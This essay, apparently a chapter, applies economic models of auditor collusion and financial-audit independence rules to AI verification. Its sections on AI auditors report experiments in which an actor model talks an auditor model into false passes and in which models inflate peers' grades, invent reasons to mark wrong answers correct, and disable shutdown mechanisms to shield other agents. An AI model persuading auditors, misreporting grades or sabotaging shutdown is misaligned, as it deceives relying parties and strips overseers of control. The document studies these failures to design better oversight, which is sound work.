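The standard model comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published in a journal in 1986. In it, a principal wants some work done, and an agent does the work and knows things about it that the principal can't observe. A supervisor sometimes discovers what the agent knows and reports to the principal. In AI verification, the agent is the auditee, the supervisor is the verifier, and the principal is whoever sets the terms on behalf of the relying parties, such as a regulator or an insurer.

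Tirole was writing about a firm's productivity, but the steps are the same for a faulty AI system. The verifier examines the system and either finds proof of a fault or finds nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it. Before the verifier reports, the auditee can offer it a side payment to hide what it found. The principal sees only the report and can base the verifier's pay on it.

The principal can prevent the deal by paying the verifier at least as much for a reported fault as the auditee could pay for silence. If S is what a false pass is worth to the auditee, and k is the share of a side payment that reaches the verifier as value, then

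reward for a reported fault ≥ k × S

No one pays a bribe under such a contract, but the possibility of bribery still costs the principal money. If the rewards are too expensive, the principal will get less use out of the verifier. Tirole's central theme was that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

### What it takes to outbid a bribe

Suppose a false pass is worth $10 million to the auditee, and the verifier receives 60% of the value of any side payment. (These figures are invented.) The auditee will pay at most $10 million, so the verifier can gain at most $6 million by not reporting a fault. The principal must therefore offer at least $6 million for a reported fault. If side payments are harder to make and the verifier receives only 20%, $2 million is enough.

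A bribe loses some of its value between the auditee and the verifier because they have to hide the payment and can't enforce their deal in court. An auditee might buy consultancy work it doesn't need, which takes up the verifier's staff time, or promise a job it may never provide. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive these losses from the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervisor's information and the supervisor's attitude to risk. A verifier that already sells other services to the auditee is probably easier to bribe, because one more contract looks like normal business. Restrictions on side business and job offers increase the losses, and so reduce the reward that the principal has to offer the verifier.

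The risk of exposure also reduces the reward the principal must offer. With the baseline 5% chance of exposure (q) and $20 million loss if exposed (L), hiding a fault costs the verifier $1 million on average, so a reward of $5 million is enough when 60% of the auditee's payment reaches the verifier. No reward would be needed at q = 30%, or at q = 10% if only 20% of the payment reached the verifier.

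Heavier penalties on the auditee have the opposite effect. Suppose a regulator fines the auditee $5 million for each reported fault. A false pass is then worth $15 million to the auditee, and up to $9 million of that can reach the verifier. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) concluded in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that the harshest possible punishment is not the best, because it raises the bribe the auditee may offer. A principal that receives the fine could use it to pay the verifier the larger reward, but a ban on selling the product would raise the bribe without bringing in any money.

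Preventing deals in which the verifier agrees not to look can require a larger reward. Suppose a fifth of systems are faulty, looking finds 80% of the faults and costs the verifier $200,000, and neither side knows beforehand which systems are faulty. The auditee then has a 16% chance of losing $10 million, so it would pay up to $1.6 million to avoid the examination, of which $960,000 would reach the verifier. A $6 million reward is also worth $960,000 on average to a verifier that looks, but looking costs it $200,000. The verifier therefore prefers the bribe unless the reward rises to $7.25 million. The increase would be much smaller if looking were cheap, which fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

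Honest verifiers also collect the reward, even though they would have reported the fault without it. A diligent verifier that examines 100 systems and reports 16 faults earns $96 million in rewards, or $960,000 per system, almost twice the yearly fee of $500,000 in the earlier example. The principal could recover the money only by charging verifiers for the right to audit, which few could afford.

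Tolerating some collusion may therefore be cheaper than preventing it, as Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) argue in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*. Suppose an insurer loses $40 million whenever a faulty system passes. Paying verifiers $6 million for each fault they report saves the insurer money only if more than 15% of them would otherwise take the bribe. This comparison leaves out the extra faults auditees might allow if they knew some verifiers would take bribes.

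Large rewards also tempt verifiers to invent faults. Tirole's model rules this out by assuming that the verifier can't forge evidence, but AI evaluators often have to interpret ambiguous behaviour. A verifier that earns $6 million per fault has a strong reason to call an AI model's mistake deception, or to threaten the auditee that it will. The principal could reduce the problem by rewarding only faults that someone else can reproduce.

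Frontier AI also lacks a principal who could offer such rewards, since a developer that hires its own verifier has no reason to pay it more for reporting problems than for hiding them.

### Adding a second verifier

Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model has two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager they check, while external auditors are expensive and never collude. In the running example, suppose an external auditor re-examines a quarter of all favourable reports and always finds the fault. A false pass then survives 75% of the time, so it is worth $7.5 million to the auditee, and $4.5 million of that can reach the internal auditor. If exposure costs the internal auditor $8 million, hiding the fault also carries an expected loss of $2 million. The reward needed to make the internal auditor report the fault therefore falls from $6 million to $2.5 million.

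This result depends on the external auditor being honest. If that auditor can take bribes too, the principal needs a third auditor to watch it, then a fourth to watch the third. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, found a way for two corruptible supervisors to police each other.

Both verifiers examine the same system, so the auditee must bribe both to get a false pass. It has $10 million to spend, so it can offer each verifier $5 million, of which only $3 million reaches the verifier. (If it offers one more, the other gets less and is easier to outbid.) A verifier earns a reward only by reporting a fault that the other hid, and the one that hid it pays a penalty. The table shows what each verifier gains, in millions of dollars, when the reward and penalty are both $4 million.

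| | B reports the fault | B hides the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports the fault** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 4, B: −1 |
| **A hides the fault** | A: −1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

Each verifier does better by reporting the fault, whatever the other does, so both report it, although each would have made $3 million if both had hidden it. The reward only needs to be slightly more than $3 million, half of what a single verifier requires. The principal never has to pay it, because neither verifier hides anything for the other to expose. The only extra cost is the second verifier's fee.

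The scheme fails if the verifiers collude with each other. Together they can collect $6 million in bribes, which is more than either could earn by exposing the other. To get them to report, the principal would have to offer the pair $6 million, as much as it would have offered one verifier, and also pay a second fee.

Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledged that the principal must prevent the supervisors from communicating, and that collusion is more likely if the game is repeated. They considered this ban realistic for a government or large corporation with a very large pool of supervisors, but frontier AI has only a few dozen evaluators, many of whom know one another. The scheme also requires both verifiers to check the same things. OpenAI's outside assessors each have a different subject, so none of them is well placed to expose a false pass by another.

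Honest mistakes are another problem. The supervisors in the model never miss anything, so a disagreement proves that one of them lied. But if two honest verifiers each find 80% of faults, independently of each other, they disagree on 32% of faulty systems. Automatic penalties for disagreement would often punish honest verifiers and give them a good reason to compare notes before reporting, which the scheme has to prevent.

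Kofman and Lawarrée thought the main obstacle was the cost of always employing two supervisors, so they looked for a cheaper version. The principal sends one supervisor and, if the report is favourable, sometimes sends another. Under reasonable rewards and penalties, this doesn't stop collusion if the principal always tells the supervisors whether they are first or second, or never tells them.

Using a second supervisor works if the principal only sometimes tells that supervisor it is second, and the agent doesn't know when. A supervisor who knows it is second also knows that the first took a bribe and that exposing the first will earn the reward, so it demands a large bribe to stay silent. The agent can't tell whether the supervisor has been informed, and doesn't find it worthwhile to offer that much.

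### Leniency in return for leniency

Two parties that deal with each other repeatedly can collude without a payment or even a conversation, because each can reward the other's leniency with its own. Verifiers that review one another's work, as accounting firms do in peer review, are in this position.

Suppose two verification firms review each other every year. A lenient review saves the firm under review $300,000 in corrections and lost business. A strict one would earn the reviewer $500,000, once, by attracting clients who want a rigorous verifier. (These figures are also invented.) After a strict review, the other firm is strict in every later year. If w is the probability that the two firms will review each other again the following year, the leniency that a strict reviewer gives up is worth

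$300,000 × w / (1 − w)

If the chance of another round (w) is 50%, the firms can expect one more round, worth $300,000, and strictness is more profitable. If it is 80%, they can expect four more, worth $1.2 million, which makes leniency more profitable. The two are equally profitable at 62.5%.

Two firms can collude without either proposing it. One may let the other's doubtful judgement pass because objecting seems harsh, notice the next year that the other has done the same, and come to expect it. Both can regard this as professional courtesy.

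Choosing reviewers at random makes it harder for firms to keep trading lenient reviews. With 30 firms, the chance of drawing the same partner the following year is about 3%, and the leniency a strict reviewer gives up is worth only about $11,000. But if other firms learn that a reviewer is harsh, any of them may retaliate when they review it. In a field of a few dozen organisations, random pairing might change which firm returns the favour without ending the exchange.

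A verifier and an auditee can reach a tacit understanding. After a gently worded report, the developer answers questions quickly and grants extra access, and the verifier words its next report gently too. The prospect of losing fees already works like an implicit bribe, but here both sides adjust their behaviour in response to each other, though the difference is often a matter of degree.

An unspoken exchange of favours leaves no contract or payment as evidence, so investigators have to look for it in the pattern of reports. A firm may be returning favours if its reports on its own reviewers are consistently milder than other firms' reports on them. This comparison needs many reviews, which frontier AI doesn't yet have.

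### Talking an AI auditor round

When one AI model audits another, the auditee may be able to change the verdict just by talking to the auditor, even though the auditor has no career or bank account to make it an obvious target for side payments. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment on this.

The experiment covered 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (developers' summaries of a model's abilities and limits). In each case, one AI model, the actor, prepared a decision and the evidence for it. The evidence always fell slightly short of what the policy required, so the right verdict was never a clear pass. A second model, the auditor, gave a private initial verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the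 reply contained any new evidence that the policy allowed.

In one example, the actor wanted to certify a model that did well overall but poorly on support for small businesses. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved remedy. When the auditor objected, the actor conceded that its evidence was incomplete but suggested certifying the model with a disclosure and leaving the weakness to later tests. The auditor then changed its verdict to a pass in about one case in eight. The post calls this "caveat laundering" because it turns a missing requirement into a caveat and then treats the caveat as permission.

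When the actor could not reply, the auditor gave no false passes in 25 cases. When the actor could reply, 12% of verdicts changed from an objection to a pass without new evidence. The researcher then reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or polished explanations in place of evidence, and the rate fell to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned model cards, particularly when the actor could see the auditor's full reasoning and reply to the exact point in doubt.

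Persuasion describes this case better than collusion or capture. It probably isn't collusion in the ordinary sense, because the auditor gained nothing from the pass, and nothing suggests that it knew the verdict was wrong and agreed to help. The post uses the word "capture", but the auditor did not depend on the actor for money or access, as that word usually implies. Larger rewards or penalties would do little for an auditor that sincerely accepts a bad argument, but limits on what the actor can see and say might help.

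One informal study can show that this failure happens, but not how common it is. If the true rate of false passes without a reply were also 12%, an auditor would still make none in 25 cases about 4% of the time, so the zero is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. The post doesn't name the models or give the number of cases behind the 12% and the 4%. If each percentage came from 25 cases, the reminder reduced the false passes from three to one, which could easily be chance. The experiment also used only borderline cases, while a typical set of audits would include many easier ones.

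Banning replies would be a poor remedy, because auditees often know things that an auditor has misunderstood. OpenAI's responses to METR's drafts led to a much larger set of transcripts and to changes in tone. The post considers a stricter rule for changing a verdict. Once the auditor has objected that a requirement lacks support, it may pass the case only if the actor supplies the evidence or the auditor explains why the requirement doesn't apply. The author worries that this is too rigid, because a new analysis of the same facts can justify changing a verdict. But the rule would at least leave a record of why the auditor dropped its objection.

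### Models that shield other models

AI models sometimes also favour a system they are assessing without communicating with it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a fictional company, each model had to assess another AI agent or manage that agent's files. If the model did the task faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down. Nobody told the model to protect the other agent. The model learned only that the agent existed and how well the two had worked together.

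Two of the scenarios involved grading. In one, the model summarised a year of financial results on behalf of another agent and graded the outcome. The figures showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In the other, the model scored 20 of an agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark.

All eight models protected other agents in at least some of the experiments, more often when the agent had been cooperative. Some raised failing scores above the threshold. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. The most extreme figures are for sabotage rather than grading. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly agent in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku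 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the shutdown was unethical. Open refusal is less dangerous for a relying party, who gets no report rather than a false one.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026) independently repeated the experiments on five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with its original set-up, its results also differed from the first run, possibly because Google had altered the model since then. A verifier that runs on another company's model may therefore become more or less lenient without notice.

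The replication's most important finding came from replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference between how often the models shielded people and how often they shielded AI agents. This counts against the idea that the models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. They may instead be reluctant to cause harm, but either way the relying party gets an inflated score.

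Researchers don't know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations from Potter and colleagues include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Google DeepMind had earlier found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Potter study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language. The scenarios were still artificial, and a model that treats them as stories may behave differently in a real audit.

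The agents under assessment did nothing to obtain this help, so the experiments show one-sided favouritism rather than collusion. AI systems that can communicate might also secretly coordinate on a false pass. If they did, a relying party could not safely treat their agreement as evidence.

An AI judge may become more lenient even without a shared history. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges the same 1,520 responses and varied only what they told the judges about the consequences of their verdicts. In some cases, they said that a bad verdict could lead to the model that wrote the responses being retrained or decommissioned. In 58 of 72 combinations of judge, consequence and kind of response, the judges flagged no more responses as unsafe than they did without this information, and usually fewer. For the most affected kind of response, the rate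 of unsafe verdicts fell by about 17% on average where judges became more lenient. With a drop of that size, a verifier that normally caught 16 of 20 faulty systems would catch about 13.

The count of 58 makes the effect look more consistent than it is. It includes combinations with no change, and a judge that already flagged nothing could not become more lenient. The combinations also share the same three judges, so they aren't 72 independent tests. Still, the fall in unsafe verdicts is large enough to matter wherever it occurs.

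All three judges tended to be more lenient when they heard that their verdict would affect whether a model was deployed. Gupta and colleagues had expected them to be stricter, because deploying an unsafe model could harm the public. A wish to save models from punishment doesn't easily explain the leniency, since deployment is not a punishment. The judges may have wanted a good outcome for the model, or any mention of high stakes may have made them reluctant to condemn it.

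## How established audit professions protect independence

Clients have chosen and paid their financial auditors since the nineteenth century, and large scandals have repeatedly led governments or the profession to add rules. IESBA's international code of ethics links most of these rules to specific dangers. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), from the British-based professional body ACCA, reproduces the current edition.

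### Threats and safeguards

An accountant who follows the code looks for threats to objectivity, judges how serious each one is, and acts on any that are above an acceptable level. The code sorts threats into five categories. The AI verification examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Threat | How it arises | Example in AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The verifier gains or loses by the result | An evaluator owns shares in the developer |
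| Self-review | The verifier checks its own earlier work | A consultancy designs a developer's safety tests and later audits them |
| Advocacy | The verifier promotes the client's position | A firm that markets a model also evaluates it |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the verifier too sympathetic or too trusting | An evaluator shares an office with the developer's staff for years |
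| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the verifier from being objective | A developer hints that a harsh report will end the evaluator's access |

An accountant who finds a threat to independence can remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. One common safeguard is a review of the audit by an accountant who took no part in it. A single relationship can pose several threats. For example, Accenture's partnership with Anthropic poses a self-interest threat because Anthropic pays Accenture, and an advocacy threat because Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools.

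The method can cover arrangements that nobody foresaw, which is useful in a field as new as AI evaluation. Its weakness is that accountants assess the threats to their own objectivity. They are supposed to consider how a reasonable outsider would see the matter, but the experiments by Moore and his colleagues suggest that people are bad at noticing their own bias. The code therefore replaces much of this judgement with fixed limits and bans for audits of public-interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

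### The main rules

Bans on selling other services to audit clients are meant to stop auditors from auditing their own work and from going easy on clients that buy profitable consultancy work. Under the international code, a firm may not sell a public-interest client any service that might lead the firm to audit its own work, however small the sums. The European Union bans services including bookkeeping, payroll, most tax work and the design of financial controls, although member states may allow some tax and valuation work. If an auditor sells a client permitted services for three years in a row, the fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2021), also restricts other services, but American auditors may sell much ordinary tax advice, and fees for permitted services are not capped.

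In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. If the audit fee had been the same in earlier years, the European cap on non-audit fees would have limited payment for the other work to $17.5 million.

Limits on fee dependence are meant to reduce auditors' fear of losing a large client. Under the international code, if one public-interest client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it issues its opinion. If this continues for five years in a row, the firm must normally resign. The code allows an exception if a regulator or professional body agrees that keeping the firm serves the public interest, for example because no other firm could do the audit. A specialist AI evaluator could often argue that no one else could do its work.

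A 15% limit is much looser than the earlier invented example about reputation would support. There, a verifier needed at least 25 equal clients, each providing at most 4% of its fees, before honesty became more profitable. A firm with seven equal clients would stay just under the 15% limit, but its expected loss from exposure would be $375,000, compared with the $1.5 million it would risk by being honest. Firm-wide limits also do not address the problem at Andersen, where only the Houston office depended heavily on Enron. The code lists dependence by a single partner or office as a threat but sets no percentage limit for it. It does forbid firms from rewarding a lead partner for selling other services to a company the partner audits.

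Rotation is meant to reduce familiarity between auditors and the companies they audit. Since the United States tightened its rules in 2003, the partner leading an audit has had to leave after five years and stay away for another five. According to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry, the rules covered only individuals, so a company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. The EU also limits audit firms to ten years with a company, according to Better Regulation's *Duration of the audit engagement*. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

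Cooling-off periods require auditors to wait before going to work for a client. The delay makes a job there less tempting during an audit. It also keeps someone who has just left the audit team from using their knowledge of how it works to get around former colleagues.

Audit committees, made up of board members, take the choice of auditor away from the executives who prepare the accounts. Under the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the committee must also approve in advance every service the auditor sells to the company. These rules help if executives want to mislead the board, but much less if the board also wants a favourable report, because the committee is part of the company being audited.

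| Rule | United States | European Union | International code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other services | List of bans, no cap on the rest | List of bans, the rest capped at 70% of average audit fees | Ban on services that might create self-review |
| One client's share of fees | No fixed limit | Over 15% for three years: audit committee considers an outside review, then allows at most two more years | Over 15% for two years: outside review considered; resignation after five |
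| Lead partner | 5 years on, 5 off | 7 on, 3 off | 7 on, 5 off |
| Audit firm | No limit | 10 years, extendable to 20 or 24, then 4 off | No general limit |
| Lead partner taking a senior post at the client | Must have been off the audit team for one year before work on the current audit began | Two years after leaving the audit | Only after the client has issued accounts for at least 12 months that the partner did not help audit |
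| Appointment | Audit committee of independent directors | Shareholders, usually from at least two candidates recommended by the audit committee | No rule |

### Whether rotation works

Rotating audit firms should reduce the financial incentive to hide faults, as well as the familiarity between auditor and client. In the baseline example, an auditor with five years of business left expects to lose $1.5 million by reporting a fault, more than it would by hiding it. With three years left, the expected cost of reporting falls to $900,000, less than the cost of hiding the fault. A limit on the firm's term should therefore help most towards the end of that term.

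Evidence from Italy fits this prediction. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms after nine years, for many years split into three three-year terms. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) compared the terms using accruals, the part of profit that rests on accounting judgements rather than cash received. Auditors were more conservative in the third term, when their contract could not be renewed, than in the first two.

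A new firm also has to learn the client's business. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran and other colleagues found that incoming Italian auditors spent 17% more hours than normal on the first year's audit while charging 16% less. They later raised their fees by more than the initial discount. Earnings quality, again judged from the accounts, was lower in the first three years after a change than later. From 2006 to 2010, South Korea required companies to change audit firms every six years. Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett (2014) found no significant change in audit quality, although audits took more hours and cost more than before.

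The evidence on rotating audit partners is also mixed. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes two American studies that found no significant decline in audit quality during a partner's five years and little or no benefit from replacing the partner. One of them found some evidence that quality fell when a new partner took over. However, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found a benefit in China, where they could see how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more common in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Departing partners may have been more careful because they knew a successor would soon review their work.

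Most of these studies infer audit quality from the client's accounts because nobody can observe it directly, and they could miss a small benefit from rotation. Still, if auditors' familiarity with their clients were the main cause of bad audits, we would expect clearer gains. For AI evaluators, rotation is probably more useful when the new evaluator re-examines some of the previous one's work.

The evidence is also mixed on whether selling other services to audit clients compromises auditors. Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 American companies in financial distress and found that auditors that earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a company might not survive. In the same year, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported that companies that bought more of these services from their auditors showed more signs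 of manipulated earnings. A ban may still be worthwhile to protect the appearance of independence, because investors can't tell which auditors the fees have influenced.

### Inspecting the auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Its inspectors review completed audits, visiting firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a levy, so it doesn't depend on fees from the auditors it inspects. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

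Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some governments refused to let in inspectors from the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared firms that the board could inspect with firms that it could not. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in ways that affect audits, but Lamoreaux did not find the same gap before inspections became possible.

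Inspections may also drive bad auditors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small American audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. The firms that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, judged partly by whether they had avoided inspection or failed to comply with it. Former clients of the firms that left were more likely to receive a warning from their next auditor. The reforms changed many things at once, so we can't attribute all of this to inspections. Public oversight of auditors reached different companies at different times, and Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used these differences to study its effects. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under oversight, presumably because they trusted the figures more.

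The inspectors' main published measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts in a deficient audit may still have been right. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
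|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. Auditors of brokerage firms did far worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports deficiencies in 66% of their audits inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024.

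None of these figures is an estimate for all audits, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk and only some at random. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky. If 20% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the true rate is 8%. Inspectors who reviewed 80 risky audits and 20 others would find about 17 deficient ones, or 17%. If they reviewed 40 risky audits and 60 others the following year, they would find about 11%, although the firm's work hadn't changed. A random sample would avoid this problem, but inspectors would find fewer faults for the same effort. A regulator could get both benefits by publishing a separate rate for the audits it picks at random.

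The 8% is also hard to interpret because the PCAOB, which carries out the inspections, has changed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. Canadian Accountant reports that the board's chair left in July 2025 at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman. The board's budget then fell by 9%, its staff by about 5%, and its members' pay by about half. By August 2026 the SEC had replaced all but one of the previous members.

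CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the improvement may reflect a more lenient regulator. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation alone would produce so large a fall from 2024, though this doesn't rule out a change in how inspectors chose the audits. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Audit firms may challenge a draft report before publication, and one explanation is that the board removed findings at their request. That process is confidential, and the post acknowledges that its explanation is speculative.

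EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The timing gives the firms some support, because Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) described better results months before the new chair took office in February 2026. But the Big Four's rate has moved with the board's leadership before, rising from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, the first year under a new chair who promised tougher enforcement. The firms have probably improved, but nobody outside the process can tell by how much. Results from an inspectorate for AI auditors would be just as hard to interpret if a government that wanted fewer obstacles for AI companies controlled its budget and appointments.

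### Certification and accreditation

A company that wants its quality or information security management certified, for example, chooses and pays a certification body. An accreditation body checks that certification body's competence and impartiality by reading its files and watching its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to recognise one another's accreditations, so a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another without a new audit.

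In the EU, each country has a single national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the certification bodies it accredits. Certification bodies therefore can't easily shop around for a lenient accreditor. Elsewhere, several accreditation bodies may compete for the same customers. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, which creates a risk that they will trade leniency. Using evaluation teams drawn from several countries reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

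The general standard for bodies that certify management systems is ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose 2015 edition openly recognises that a client's payment is a potential threat to impartiality. It names self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation, four of the accountants' five threats. A certification body has to keep identifying such risks and show how it deals with them. It also has to follow several firm rules:

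- It may not offer consultancy on management systems, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client.
- It may not use an auditor who has advised the client on its management system within the past two years.
- It may not suggest that certification would be simpler, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant.
- The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must be different from those who carried out the audit.

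The rule about consultants binds only the certification body, so it would not restrain a software vendor such as Delve from promising quick certification.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 applies these requirements to bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Such a body must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, including all its rules on impartiality, and additional requirements for AI. Many of these concern competence, such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. This should help prevent rubber-stamping, because a body that allows too little time for an audit breaks the standard even if it has no conflict of interest.

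Neither standard limits the share of a certification body's income that may come from one client, or requires the client to change certification bodies after a fixed period. On these points they are weaker than the European rules for financial auditors. But they more strictly separate the people who collect the evidence from those who make the decision, which makes it harder for a client to gain approval by winning over a single auditor. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, so even one issued impartially does not show that a particular model is safe.

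### EY and Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, refused to approve its 2019 accounts. About €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian banks could not be found and probably never existed. EY had approved the company's accounts for roughly a decade.

Most of the usual safeguards were in force when EY audited Wirecard. European law limited the other services EY could sell to Wirecard and required EY to rotate its lead audit partners, and Germany had a public regulator for auditors. Wirecard provided only a small part of EY's income. However, Wirecard had no separate audit committee until 2019, and Germany at the time allowed many companies to keep the same audit firm for more than ten years.

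The most damaging failure was in a routine audit test, in which the auditor confirms a large cash balance by writing directly to the bank. According to the *Financial Times*, between 2016 and 2018 EY did not do this for a Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's money, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. A whistleblower warned EY of fraud in 2016, and EY's own specialists investigated, but the firm kept approving the accounts.

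Rules on fees and services can remove a reason for auditors to keep quiet about a fault, but they don't ensure that auditors confirm a client's balances directly with its bank. EY may have been too trusting after years of auditing Wirecard, which rotation rules are supposed to prevent. But a new partner who accepted the same documents would have reached the same conclusion. EY described the case as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors. That is true, but confirming balances directly is meant to catch a client that forges documents.

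A second check eventually helped expose the fraud. In late 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special investigation, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify large parts of the company's business or its cash. EY then asked two banks in the Philippines directly for confirmation, and they replied that the documents were false.

The public regulator had not prevented any of this. In 2023 it found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018, fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest entities for two years. The fine was tiny for a firm of EY's size, though the ban and the loss of clients such as Commerzbank cost it more. The regulator's head lost his post after telling a parliamentary inquiry that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's audits.

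### TÜV Rheinland and PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. The implants carried the European CE mark, which PIP could use because TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved its quality system.

The system had the standard protections. TÜV Rheinland was legally separate from PIP, a German authority supervised it, and its inspectors returned regularly. In a case later brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's Court of Justice noted that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It had never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants.

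PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had told staff to hide evidence of the unapproved silicone from the inspectors, which was easy because PIP had advance notice of their visits. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines regulator visited the factory after reports of ruptured implants and uncovered the fraud.

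TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that it had done what the law required. The Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017. It held that a certification body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that it had.

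Accreditation might not have exposed the problem. A supervisor who watched TÜV Rheinland's auditors at PIP would have seen them follow the accepted procedure and inspect a factory that had been prepared for their visit. The supervisor would have had to repeat part of the audit with a better method to find the problem.

The EU has since changed its rules for medical devices, which now require an unannounced visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. The lead auditor normally may not inspect the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. An AI company that knows when an evaluation will take place has similar opportunities to prepare. It could submit one version of a model for testing and release another, so an evaluator needs to sample the system that customers use.

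## Changing who appoints, pays and re-checks the verifier

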